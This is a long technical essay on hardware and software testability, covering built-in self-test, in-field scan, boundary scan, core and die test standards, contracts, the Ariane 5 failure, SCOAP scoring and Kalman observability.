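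A control point that helps expose one fault can hide another, because the forced value overrides the real one. *Built-In Self Test*, a set of lecture slides from Auburn University, describes a remedy that divides the test into phases of, for example, 256 patterns and activates only some of the test points in each phase. Designers choose the points for each phase to reach faults that earlier phases missed.

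Another approach biases the patterns. If each of the 32 inputs is 1 with a probability of 31/32 instead of 1/2, all 32 are 1 in about 36 percent of patterns, and each pattern with a single 0 appears about once in 86 patterns. A wide OR gate needs the opposite bias, so a chip may need several sets of weights, which require memory or extra logic. Agrawal and colleagues cite work in which weighted patterns covered more than 98 percent of the faults in ten designs, matching the coverage of patterns calculated for specific faults. The chip can also store a few calculated patterns for the faults that remain.

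### Memory blocks

Memories suit self-test because each cell should return the value last written to it, so the right answer is always known. A typical test writes 0 to every cell, then goes up through the addresses, reading each 0 and replacing it with a 1, and then comes back down, reading each 1 and replacing it with a 0. A stuck cell fails one of these reads. If writing a 1 to cell 7 also sets cell 8 to 1, the upward pass reads a 1 from cell 8 instead of a 0. The test hardware needs little more than an address counter, a data source and a comparator.

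Memory cells sit closer together than ordinary logic, so they need a broader fault model that includes cells that affect their neighbours, cells that fail only when their neighbours hold certain values, and address circuits that select the wrong cell. According to Agrawal and colleagues, most self-tests for memories inside larger chips still checked only for stuck cells in 1993. Kinoshita and Saluja had already designed a memory self-test that compacts the responses with a one-bit counter and uses test data chosen so that aliasing cannot occur. It took up less than 1 percent of the chip for memories of four million bits or more.

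### Three designs and their costs

Intel's 80386 processor tested part of itself exhaustively. Self-test logic covered three programmable logic arrays, which are regular grids of gates that generate control signals, and the memory that held the processor's internal instructions. The largest array had 19 inputs, so testing every input combination took 2^19, or 524,288, clock cycles, which is about 33 milliseconds at 16 MHz. If the test found no error, one of the processor's registers contained zero at the end.

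AT&T built self-test into seven custom chips by connecting each chip's storage cells into one large ring that generated test patterns and compacted the responses at the same time. In the six chips with full self-test, this added an average of 20 percent more logic and 13 percent more active area. AT&T simulated faults in four of the chips, and the tests detected an average of 92 percent of them. That average excludes the parts of each chip that the self-test didn't reach, such as the buffers at the pins, and is below the 95 percent that the tutorial gives as a practical requirement for complex chips.

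IBM's RISC System/6000 computers had a small test processor on each chip that took up less than 3 percent of the area. That figure isn't directly comparable with AT&T's 13 percent, because the IBM chips already had full scan and the 3 percent excludes the area of the scan cells. The RISC System/6000 could also test for slow paths by applying two clock pulses at normal speed between loading a pattern and reading the result.

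The tutorial finds that self-test saves little on the cost of testing a single chip, and bases its case on the benefits over the rest of the product's life. A computer can signal a circuit board to test itself, the board passes the signal to each chip, and the results return the same way, so a technician learns which chip to replace. The usual alternative was to press a bed of metal pins against the board, which required taking the board out of the machine. For boards with chips packed densely on both sides, such fixtures were very expensive or impossible to build.

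### Testing chips after they ship

Many chips that control car brakes test their own logic and memory each time the car starts, without a factory tester. The tests run before the control software because the test patterns overwrite whatever the storage cells hold. They are useful for finding faults in parts that act only when something else breaks, such as a backup circuit or an error detector, because these faults can otherwise go unnoticed for years. The tests have to finish quickly, and they cannot find a fault that develops later in the same drive.

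Servers may run for months without a restart, so they need tests that can run during normal operation. Intel introduced In-Field Scan for this purpose with its fifth-generation Xeon server processors. According to Intel, it lets a server's owner run a subset of the factory scan tests on one core while the other cores keep working. A companion test, Array BIST, uses a dedicated test module to check the core's caches and many of its smaller memories, and needs no stored patterns.

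According to *In-Field Scan*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, the operating system first loads hashes (short digital fingerprints) for Intel's test patterns, then loads the patterns into a reserved area of memory. It then stops everything on the chosen core for up to 200 milliseconds to run the test, and the result is "pass", "fail" or "untested". An interrupted test is recorded as "untested" rather than as a pass, and the operator can restart it. The Linux driver tests one core at a time, so one batch of tests on a 64-core processor takes up to about 13 seconds.

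Factory tests miss some defects that appear only in use. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing*, by Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues (including engineers from Intel, AMD and Arm), singles out defects that slow a signal by a fraction of a clock tick. These cause wrong results only on paths with no time to spare, and often only at a particular voltage or temperature. Factory equipment holds both very steady, so tests there can miss these defects. A delay that is harmless at the factory can also grow as the chip ages. David Lerner of Intel told a 2023 panel that timing defects missed at the factory were the biggest contributor to chip failures in use (Semiconductor Engineering, *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption*).

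Data-centre operators therefore also test with ordinary software. Macieira and colleagues describe three ways for such a program to get the expected answers it needs. It can repeat a calculation later, run it on a different core, or compute the same result by a different method. OpenDCDiag, Intel's open-source framework for these tests, provides the first two. It also records the starting point of its random-number generator, so an engineer can recreate the inputs that exposed a fault. Intel's foreground runs of its full diagnostic tool take about 45 minutes each, and Intel has found that the tool and In-Field Scan catch different failures.

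These tests have developed quickly. In August 2024, according to the Linux kernel's change log, developers added support for a newer Intel test that reuses the factory's test suite and the observation points built into the chip. After the test, the core returns to its earlier state and resumes work. A December 2024 patch extended the driver to a later Intel server processor, code-named Clearwater Forest. In AI hardware, NVIDIA has announced that its Rubin platform will let graphics processors run diagnostics without taking the whole rack offline, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

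### Who tests the tester?

Self-test circuitry is made on the same production line as the rest of the chip, so it can have the same defects. A faulty self-test may pass a bad chip or reject a good one. These errors are accidental, which makes them a simpler problem than dishonest self-reports from a system that benefits from them.

Nakamura and colleagues calculated how much a faulty self-test matters in an example where 90 percent of chips come off the line without a functional defect and the self-test takes up 5 percent of the chip's area. The self-test detects 95 percent of possible faults when it works and 40 percent when it is itself faulty. Because the chance that it is faulty is only about 0.6 percent, its average coverage falls from 95 to 94.7 percent. By a standard formula for defect level, this raises the number of bad chips among those that pass from 5,254 to 5,569 per million.

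That increase of about 6 percent assumes a mature production line. When a product is new, perhaps only half the chips are good, so more of the self-tests are faulty too, and the number of bad chips that pass can rise by 20 to 150 percent. The effect also grows as coverage approaches 99 percent, because so few bad chips get past a good test that those passed by a faulty self-test make up a large share of the total. An unreliable self-test therefore does the most harm to manufacturers who aim for the highest quality. The calculations assume that self-test faults never affect the chip's normal work, and the 40 percent coverage is also assumed rather than measured.

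One remedy is to test the self-test first. *Effect of BIST Pretest on IC Defect Level* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2006) considers a pretest that runs the registers from a known starting state and checks whether they reach the right final value. It cannot check the wires between the registers and the circuit they test. If the pretest finds 30 percent of the self-test's own faults, the example's 5,569 bad chips per million fall to 5,474, less than a third of the way back to 5,254. The manufacturer also has to discard chips that are faulty only in their self-test and would have worked for a customer. A thorough pretest would need outside equipment, which built-in self-test was meant to avoid.

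### False alarms in military aircraft

Military aircraft have carried built-in test equipment for decades, and it has sometimes been unreliable in daily use. Many of the signals it checks, such as voltages, temperatures and timings, vary in normal flight. Limits that are too narrow cause false alarms, and limits that are too wide miss real faults.

Maintenance of the B-1B bomber depended on an on-board test system. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1988), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that problems with this system limited the Air Force's ability to maintain the aircraft as planned. The Air Force decided that contractors had to change the system's specifications, partly to reduce false reports of failed parts. Replacing the system's ground data processor would cost an estimated $34 million. Maintenance kept the bombers out of use for 47 to 66 percent of hours each month, against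 an expected 25 percent, although shortages of support equipment and repair instructions also delayed the work.

In 1989, GAO reported that the built-in equipment for checking the readiness of electronic warfare systems on other aircraft frequently failed to detect defective items. The Defense Department disputed the report and pointed to improvements in reliability. GAO considered those arguments in *Electronic Warfare* and stood by its finding.

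Malcolm and Highland's defence study of the causes of false alarms, *Analysis of Built-in-Test (BIT) False Alarm Conditions*, concluded that these alarms seriously reduce the usefulness of built-in test because they waste maintenance work and can weaken missions. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong on the ground often cannot tell whether the alarm was false or the fault appears only in flight. Sending the part for repair costs money, but putting it back risks another failure in the air.

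False alarms are awkward to measure because the percentage of alarms that are false depends on how often parts fail. Suppose an aircraft's self-test reports 90 real faults and 10 false alarms in 1,000 flight hours, so 10 percent of its alarms are false. If the manufacturer then improves the parts and only 10 real faults occur in the next 1,000 hours, half the alarms are false, even though the self-test works exactly as before. Hutchings and Willis (1993), in *Diagnostic performance*, proposed measuring flight hours per false alarm instead, which gives 100 in both cases.

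External test equipment remained necessary. In 2001 the Air Force and Navy had a joint programme for a flight-line tester to check whether radar warning receivers and radar jammers were ready for use, and GAO's *Electronic Combat* (2001) recommended that the services consider using the tester more widely.

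## Testing parts through defined interfaces

A circuit board can fail even when every chip on it passes its self-test, because those tests don't cover the solder joints and wires between the chips. Testing these connections requires access to each chip's interface, the set of points where a part exchanges signals with the parts around it. A tester who can set and read every value that crosses an interface can check the part separately from its neighbours, and the wiring separately from the parts.

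### Boundary scan

Boundary scan lets testers check the wires on a board without pressing a bed of metal pins against it. IEEE published the method in 1990 as standard 1149.1, based on the work of an industry body, the Joint Test Action Group. Many engineers call the method JTAG.

A chip that follows the standard has a scan cell between each signal pin and the logic inside. The cell normally lets the signal through unchanged, but in test mode it can put a chosen value on the pin or capture the value that arrives there. The cells form a chain around the edge of the chip, and four or five extra pins carry the chain's data, clock and control signals. The board's designer can join the chains of several chips into one. Slides from an IEEE working group (2016) describe the result as a "virtual test probe".

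To check the wiring, the tester disconnects the chips' own logic and sends a different code down each wire, one bit per test pattern. In this example, wires 2 and 3 are shorted together and wire 4 is broken. A 0 overrides a 1 on the shorted wires, and the broken wire always reads as 1.

| Wire | Code sent | Code received | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 001 | sound |
| 2 | 010 | 010 | shorted to wire 3 |
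| 3 | 011 | 010 | shorted to wire 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 111 | broken |

To test the wires between chips, a tester gives each wire its own binary code and sends the codes as a series of patterns, each carrying one bit for every wire. If wire 3 returns wire 2's code, the tester knows to look for a short between them. No two wires share a code, so a short always corrupts at least one of them. No wire gets a code of all 0s or all 1s, because a broken wire can return either. Three patterns are therefore enough for six wires, and ten for 1,022. The tester doesn't need to know what any of the chips do. But the patterns move slowly compared with normal traffic, so a wire that passes may still garble data at full speed.

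### Blocks from other suppliers

A large chip often contains blocks, called cores, that its maker bought from other firms. Suppliers test ordinary chips before shipping them, but a core's supplier ships only a design, so no one can check the core for dust or broken wires until the buyer manufactures the whole chip. The buyer then has to test a block whose inner workings the supplier may keep secret, sometimes by encrypting the design.

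IEEE 1500 divides the work of testing a core between its supplier and the chip designer who buys it. The supplier knows the core's internal design, so it writes the test patterns and expected responses and delivers them with the core in a common format, the Core Test Language. The designer applies the patterns through a wrapper, a ring of cells around the core. In normal operation, the wrapper lets signals pass through unchanged. For an internal test, it isolates the core from its surroundings and feeds it the supplier's patterns. For an external test, it checks the wiring between this core and the next. The designer also adds the paths that carry patterns from the chip's pins to each wrapper and chooses their width. A wider path shortens the test but takes up more of the chip.

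IEEE presents the IEEE 1500 standard as applying the idea behind boundary scan to cores on a chip instead of chips on a board. Work on it began in 1997, and the current revision dates from 2022. A common wrapper is useful only if suppliers build it correctly, and *IEEE Standard 1500 Compliance Verification for Embedded Cores* (Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2008) addresses how to check that they do.

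The buyer can't tell from the wrapper whether the supplier's test patterns are good. A supplier often writes them without knowing which factory will make the chip or how many defects the buyer can tolerate. Patterns with low coverage let bad chips through, and very thorough ones may take too long to run. The supplier keeps its design secret to protect it, which makes it hard for the buyer to judge whether the patterns have either problem.

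Manufacturers now also stack bare chips, or dies. If each die has a 95 percent chance of being good, a stack of four has an 81 percent chance, and one bad die can make three good ones unusable. Testers therefore want to check each die before stacking, the partial stack during assembly, and the finished stack. Stacking hides most of the contacts, so testers can reach the upper dies only through the lower ones. IEEE 1838, published in 2019, makes the dies work together so that outside equipment can reach all of them, according to imec's *A design for test standard for test access in 3D integrated circuits* (2020). New Electronics' *Standard allows stacked dies in 3D ICs to connect with test equipment* lists the standard's main elements as a wrapper around each die, a one-bit line that carries control instructions up the stack, and an optional wider path for large volumes of test data.

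The standard does not fully cover products that combine dies from several design groups. The connections between these dies are dense and prone to defects. According to 3D InCites' *IEEE P3405*, the circuits that test and repair those connections are spread across dies from different groups, so the groups need a shared design. An IEEE working group is writing one.

### Unit tests, stand-ins and contracts

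Programmers can put an interface almost anywhere, because dividing a program uses no chip area. A unit test runs one piece of a program, often a single function, on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value.

Most functions depend on others. Suppose a shop's program has a function that converts an order from dollars to euros at a rate it requests from a bank. The rate changes all day, so the programmer can't write a test with the correct result in advance. The programmer replaces the bank with a stand-in, a few lines of code that always return 0.90, and checks that a $50 order comes to €45. The stand-in can also return an error or no answer, which would be hard to arrange with a real bank.

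A stand-in reflects only what its author believes about the part it replaces. If the bank starts quoting dollars per euro instead of euros per dollar, the unit test will still pass, but the shop will charge the wrong price.

A contract states in writing what a function and its caller may assume about each other. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) recommends giving a function a precondition, which its caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. A function that finds whole-number square roots might require an input *n* of at least 0 and guarantee a result *r* such that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². For an input of 30 it should return 5, since 25 ≤ 30 < 36.

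The postcondition is an oracle that works for every input, so nobody has to list the right answers. A contract violation also shows where the mistake is. A negative input is the caller's mistake, while a result of 6 for 30 is the function's. With suitable tools, an engineer can prove once that the function satisfies its contract, then rely on the contract alone when checking code that calls it.

Writing contracts takes time, and many programmers skip it. Language models have reduced this work. *ConVer* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes contracts for the functions of a C program and a verifier checks the program piece by piece. With three different models, the tool verified 82 to 96 percent of 45 benchmark programs. On a harder set, it verified 46 to 62 percent, and the results depended more on the model.

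A contract can be wrong. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested how well language models could write contracts from plain-language descriptions. On the first try, 66.7 to 81.1 percent of the contracts were sound according to a verifier, and with ten tries the success rate rose to 90.0 to 93.9 percent. Some contracts were consistent with every test case but still failed verification.

### What testing the parts saves

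Suppose a system has ten parts and each can be in ten states. Checking every state of each part separately takes 10 × 10 = 100 checks, while checking every combination takes 10^10. At one check a second, the separate checks take less than two minutes and the combinations take about 317 years. The parts also have to fit together, so their connections need checking too. If the parts form a chain, each of the nine connections has 100 combinations of neighbouring states, which adds 900 checks for a total of 1,000.

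Dividing the work helps even when testers don't try every combination, and few do. If each of ten parts has a 90 percent chance of being sound, all ten are sound only 35 percent of the time, and a failed test of the whole assembly doesn't show which part to replace. Efatmaneshnik and Ryan, in *On Relationship of System Testability, Reliability and Modularity*, simulated 41 ways of grouping ten components for testing, with tests that sometimes miss defects. Testing the groups before the whole assembly cut the expected cost by more than half compared with testing all ten at once, and groups of nearly equal size were cheapest. The simulation ignored the cost of writing a separate test plan for each group, so the real saving would be smaller.

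The arithmetic holds only if the parts affect one another solely through their interfaces, whether they are chips, functions or the steps of a plan that a reviewer checks one at a time. If part 3 misbehaves only when part 8 is in a certain state, and no interface between them accounts for this, all 1,000 checks can pass without revealing the fault.

*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) explains why digital logic comes close to meeting the condition. A gate that runs on five volts reads anything up to 0.5 volts as 0 and anything from 4.5 volts as 1, so each gate removes small disturbances. A gate also draws almost no power from the gate that drives it, so it behaves the same alone as among a million others.

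Whitney concludes that mechanical parts behave differently once they are connected, and that engineers must check them again in the assembled system. For example, a propeller resists the turbine that turns it, which changes how the turbine runs. Engineers test car engines and transmissions against an artificial load because the results would mean little without one. Side effects such as vibration and heat carry as much power as the machine's useful work, so designers cannot simply filter them out.

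Even chips meet the condition only approximately. A chip can heat its neighbours, disturb signals in nearby wires or overload a shared power supply, and none of these effects appears in a diagram of its inputs and outputs. Chip makers therefore often run system-level tests, in which finished chips run real software in something like their final system. *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (2021) describes faults that appear only in these tests, because the chip's electrical and timing interactions with other components are too complex or too poorly defined to model on a tester. Engineers can rarely trace such a failure to a particular gate. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that system-level tests, which can last several hours, catch many test escapes, meaning defective chips that passed earlier tests. Several times, the number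 of new escapes fell until the tests seemed complete, but further testing found many more.

### Ariane 5, flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a component that had worked well on Ariane 4.

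The component was the inertial reference system, a box containing sensors and a computer that measures how the rocket is moving and sends the data to the main on-board computer. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one spare. Their software included a routine that aligns the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not require 45 minutes or more of realignment. That feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

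The routine calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value no longer fit. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The spare failed first, and the active unit, running the same software on nearly the same data, failed about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

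Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that the unprotected values either had physical limits or a large margin of safety, which was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4's trajectory.

Two stages of testing could have caught the mistake. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board noted that the supplier could have exposed the failure by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding in simulated acceleration signals.

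Later, the project simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but used software in place of both inertial units. The original plan included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992. It argued that they were already fully qualified, that the artificial test signals would not be precise enough, that only a model could simulate certain failures, and that the simulator updated every six milliseconds while the unit worked in one-millisecond steps. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier tests or earlier use had validated such critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

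The rocket's acceleration reached the unit through its sensors, which were its most important inputs, and not through a hidden side channel. The written description of the interface failed because it omitted the range of motion the unit would experience, and every later test left it out too. The stand-ins reproduced the unit's normal output, so they could not shut down for a reason that nobody had anticipated. The spare did not help because it protected against random hardware faults, and both units had the same design error.

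Jézéquel and Meyer call the accident a reuse error and argue that a contract would probably have prevented it. They propose a precondition on the conversion that limits the horizontal value to a stated maximum. Anyone adapting the software for Ariane 5 would then have had to check that the new rocket stayed within that limit.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts this. The programmers thought an overflow so unlikely that they might never have written the precondition, and a reviewer at the supplier would not have had the trajectory needed to check it. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer suggest is also faulty. It sets no lower limit, and it applies to an integer, although the failing conversion started from a floating-point number. Garlington argues that an integrated system test would have exposed the problem without any change to the code. Jézéquel replied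 that the article had more modest aims than Garlington supposed.

Garlington is right that the evidence for the missing test is stronger, because the investigators' simulation reproduced the failure, while nobody can rerun the reviews. But the Board also wrote that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, and that one for this unit would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a declaration serves much of the same purpose as a contract without needing a special programming language, though it would have helped only if it had reached someone who knew the trajectory.

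The Board recommended complete simulations before every mission, using as much real equipment as possible. Furniss reported in Flight International that the corrective measures together could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

### The price of modularity

Dividing a product into separately testable parts makes it easier to develop. In Whitney's comparison, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with three million parts into production in three years, while an aircraft with as many parts might need 5,000 people for five years. Once chip designers have verified the basic elements, they can combine them almost freely.

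Aircraft makers do not simply copy this approach, because each interface in a machine adds weight and takes up space. The connector between a disk drive and a computer can be far stronger than its tiny current requires, so manufacturers can standardize it with little penalty. A joint that transmits an engine's power has no such margin. Designers also save weight by giving one part several functions. The case of a car's automatic transmission carries the driving load, holds the oil, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. Whitney argues that a machine with a separate part for each function would be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy.

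Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, looked for this pattern in everyday products. They took apart a desk phone, a mobile phone, a desktop computer and a laptop, and recorded which components connect to which. They then scored each product on its number of functions per component, which is higher in integrated designs, and on two indexes that are higher in modular designs, one developed by Guo and Gershenson and one of their own.

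| Product | Functions per component | Guo and Gershenson index | Hölttä and colleagues' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Mobile phone | 4.64 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

All three measures rank the portable product as more integrated in both pairs, although the two phones hardly differ on the Guo and Gershenson index. The laptop's motherboard connects to nearly every other component. Two pairs of products are little evidence for a general law. The scores also don't show how much heavier a fully modular laptop would be, only that designers working under tight limits on size, weight and power chose not to build one.

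Hölttä and colleagues cite a Boeing comparison that comes closer to measuring the performance lost by giving each function its own part. A conventional airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and a tail for control. In Boeing's blended-wing concept, a single body contributes to all three functions. For about 480 passengers and a range of 8,700 nautical miles, Boeing projected that the blended design, which it had not built, would weigh 19 percent less when empty and burn 32 percent less fuel per seat.

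Hölttä and colleagues cite the product-design researcher Karl Ulrich, who holds that modular designs can optimize the performance of single parts but integrated designs do better on the size and weight of the whole product. According to The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, the business theorist Clayton Christensen also argued that interdependent designs optimize performance. In *Systems Architectures and Innovation*, Miraglia objects that treating the choice as a simple trade-off can mislead, because the same system can be both modular and integrated. A laptop with a crowded motherboard and standard sockets along its edge is an example.

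In software, interface checks mostly require extra computing time and test effort. Protecting the remaining three variables on Ariane would have used some of the processor's limited capacity. Garlington adds that if a team switches on contract checks for testing and removes them for flight, it flies different code from what it tested. Testing both versions takes time away from other tests.

Whitney points out that replacing one part of an integrated product means building and testing another complete product, because engineers can see how the new part interacts with the old ones only by testing them together.

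## Choosing where to measure

Test points use up pins, chip area or computing time, so engineers can measure only a few of the places they would like. Breuer and Carlan report that chips and circuit boards usually have very few spare connections for testing. They recommend using them for storage cells that hold the system's control state, parts many gates from any pin, wires where many signals meet or branch out, and duplicate circuits whose faults would otherwise stay hidden.

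A bus is an especially good place to measure because so many signals cross it. The Fairchild/Mostek 3870, a one-chip computer, had a single test pin. When a tester activated it, one of the chip's ordinary ports fed values onto the internal bus and another showed what the bus was carrying. Few wires are such obvious choices, so designers use programs to score every wire as a possible test point.

### Scoring the wires

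The best-known scoring method is SCOAP (Sandia Controllability/Observability Analysis Program), which Goldstein, an engineer at Sandia Laboratories, published in 1979. For a circuit without memory, it gives each wire three scores, for how hard the wire is to set to 0, to set to 1, and to read at an output. Higher scores mean more difficulty. In circuits with memory, each wire gets three more scores, which roughly count clock ticks.

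The program gives a difficulty score of 1 to setting a circuit input to either value and 0 to reading a circuit output. It adds 1 to each score it calculates at a gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so the program sums the scores for setting each input to 1. A single 0 input makes the output 0, so for a 0 the program uses the lowest score for setting any input to 0. For an OR gate, it sums the input scores for a 0 and uses the lowest for a 1. To read one input of a gate, a tester must read the gate's output and hold the other inputs at values that let the signal through, so the program sums the scores for those steps.

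In the two-gate circuit from the first section, A and B feed an AND gate, whose output G joins C in an OR gate to produce Y. The scores are:

| Wire | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 0 |

To detect G stuck at 0, a tester must set G to 1 and read it. Lecture notes from the University of New Mexico score the fault by adding the difficulty of each step, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. Every stuck-at fault on A and B also scores 5, and no other fault in the circuit scores higher. If the designer runs a wire from G to a pin, the difficulty of reading G falls to 0 and that of reading A or B falls to 2, so all five scores fall to 3. A designer can repeat this calculation for each possible test point to compare their benefits without generating any tests.

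The calculation is fast because the program passes through the circuit only twice, once forwards and once backwards. According to the New Mexico notes, estimating fault coverage this way gives an error of only 3 to 5 percent and takes a tiny fraction of the computing time that fault simulation needs.

SCOAP counts the values that a tester has to choose, so it suits tests written for particular faults much better than random patterns. The 32-input AND gate from the section on built-in self-test scores only 33 for a 1 at its output, although random patterns almost never produce that 1. Designers of built-in self-test therefore use a version that multiplies probabilities instead of adding counts. Breuer and Carlan compared SCOAP with TMEAS, a Bell Laboratories program whose scores also shrink very quickly as a gate gains inputs, and found SCOAP closer to the intuitive idea of controllability.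 Their judgment is fair when a tester can choose the inputs, but TMEAS better matches how random patterns behave.

### Good scores for an undetectable fault

Suppose the designer of the two-gate circuit connects C to A, so that one input supplies both. G still costs 3 to set to 1 and 2 to read, and the score for G stuck at 0 is still 5. But no test can now detect that fault:

| A, B | G, sound circuit | Y, sound circuit | Y with G stuck at 0 |
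|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting G to 1 requires A to be 1, while reading G requires A to be 0. Each is easy alone, but they can't happen together, so no test can detect G stuck at 0. Savir (1983) showed in *Good Controllability and Observability Do Not Guarantee Good Testability* that it is easy to find examples where setting and reading a signal are each easy but testing it is not. In some of them, the fault is very hard to detect rather than impossible.

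In one hard case, a circuit reads a 20-bit number. A wire inside it carries 1 when the number is at least 524,288, and an output shows the wire's value only when the number is at most 524,288. Only 524,288 itself meets both conditions, so just one of the 1,048,576 possible patterns would expose the wire stuck at 0. About half of all inputs set the wire to 1 and about half make it readable, so multiplying the two fractions would wrongly suggest that a quarter of random patterns expose the fault.

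SCOAP makes this mistake because it treats the two requirements as independent, even when they depend on the same input. Some programs account for the dependence, but according to the New Mexico notes, the running time of one of them, PREDICT, grows exponentially on some circuits. So it is safer to treat SCOAP's scores as hints and, as Motohara and Fujiwara did, add test points where a test generator actually gets stuck.

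Lecture slides from National Taiwan University note that in a circuit without memory, an undetectable fault is also redundant, because the circuit gives the same answers with or without it. Here Y always equals A, so the designer could delete both gates. But redundancy is sometimes deliberate, as in a backup circuit, and a test point on G would then reveal the fault.

### Two tanks and one gauge

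Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, has an exact test for whether a set of instruments is enough to work out a system's state from a series of readings over time. Rudolf Kalman introduced the test around 1960. It applies to systems in which the next value of each state variable is a weighted sum of the present values.

Suppose water runs from an upper tank into a lower one, and from there down a drain. Each minute the upper tank passes on a tenth of its water, and the lower tank loses a fifth:

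next upper = 0.9 × upper

next lower = 0.1 × upper + 0.8 × lower

An engineer who can afford only one gauge can find the levels of both tanks by putting it on the lower one and taking two readings. Suppose it reads 50 litres, then 48 a minute later. The lower tank drains a fifth of its water each minute, so 40 of the first 50 litres stayed and the other 8 came from the upper tank. The upper tank drains a tenth of its water into the lower one each minute, so it held 80 litres at the first reading.

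A gauge on the upper tank would read 80, 72, 64.8 and so on, whether the lower tank was full or empty. No number of readings would show the lower tank's level, because the lower tank doesn't affect the upper one. If a pump sent some of the lower tank's water back up, a gauge on either tank would be enough to work out both levels.

Kalman's condition reduces this to arithmetic. Each reading is a weighted sum of the two starting levels, and the weights form a row of numbers:

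| Gauge on | Row for the first reading (upper, lower) | Row for the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tank | 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Upper tank | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0 |

With two unknown levels, the engineer needs two independent rows, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. The lower gauge provides them, but the upper gauge does not, because its second row is 0.9 times its first. In general, let *A* be the table of weights that turns one state into the next, and *c* the row that describes the gauge. A system with *n* unknowns is observable exactly when the rows *c*, *cA*, *cA*², …, *cA*^(n−1) are independent. Further readings don't need checking because their rows are always combinations of the first *n*.

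Kalman's condition is either met or not, and a system can meet it even when small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimate. With the pipe described above, a one-litre error in the second reading changes the estimate for the upper tank by 10 litres. If the pipe passed on only a thousandth of the water each minute, the system would still meet the condition, but the same error would change the estimate by 1,000 litres.

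The estimate also depends on the equations being right. If the lower tank develops a leak of one litre a minute, the second reading is 47, and the engineer calculates 70 litres in the upper tank instead of 80. The equations then predict a third reading of 43.9 litres and the gauge shows 43.8, a difference few engineers would notice. Another gauge on the upper tank would reveal the problem at once, even though it is unnecessary under Kalman's condition.

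### How a program hides its faults

Programmers aren't limited by pins and can print any value, but a large program computes too many values for anyone to check. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, look for the places where a mistake would be most likely to go unnoticed. A fault causes a failure only if an input makes the program execute the faulty statement, the statement then corrupts the program's state (the values of its variables), and the wrong value then reaches the output.

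Voas and Miller estimate each probability experimentally with a tool called PISCES. To find how often a program executes a statement, the tool adds a line that records each visit, then runs the program on random inputs. To find how often a fault there would corrupt the program's state, it makes a small change to the statement, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and compares the resulting state with the original's. If 345 of 1,000 executions give a different state, the estimate is 0.345.

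For the last condition, the tool pauses the program just after the statement, replaces one variable's value with a random one, and lets it continue. One way to choose the new value, described in Voas, *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*, is to draw it from between half and one and a half times the old one. If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3. If half of all inputs reach the statement, a fault there would cause a failure in about 5 percent of random tests (0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3).

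The tool needs no oracle because it compares the program with altered copies of itself, without checking whether either is correct, so it can run unattended. But the accuracy of its estimates is limited by the quality of the artificial faults it uses. Each fault affects only one statement, and Voas concedes that checking whether each one resembles a real programmer's mistake would take too much work, so the tool creates them by fixed rules.

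Voas, Miller and Payne (1993), in *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric to Static Cyclomatic Complexity*, applied the PISCES tool to automatic landing software for the Boeing 737. The version they analyzed had about 3,000 lines in 58 functions. No commercial aircraft carried it, and NASA knew of no failure in it. The tool's working copy of the program was about ten times the size of the original. The analysis used 2,000 simulated landings in calm air, moderate wind and strong gusts, and took 55 hours on a workstation of the time.

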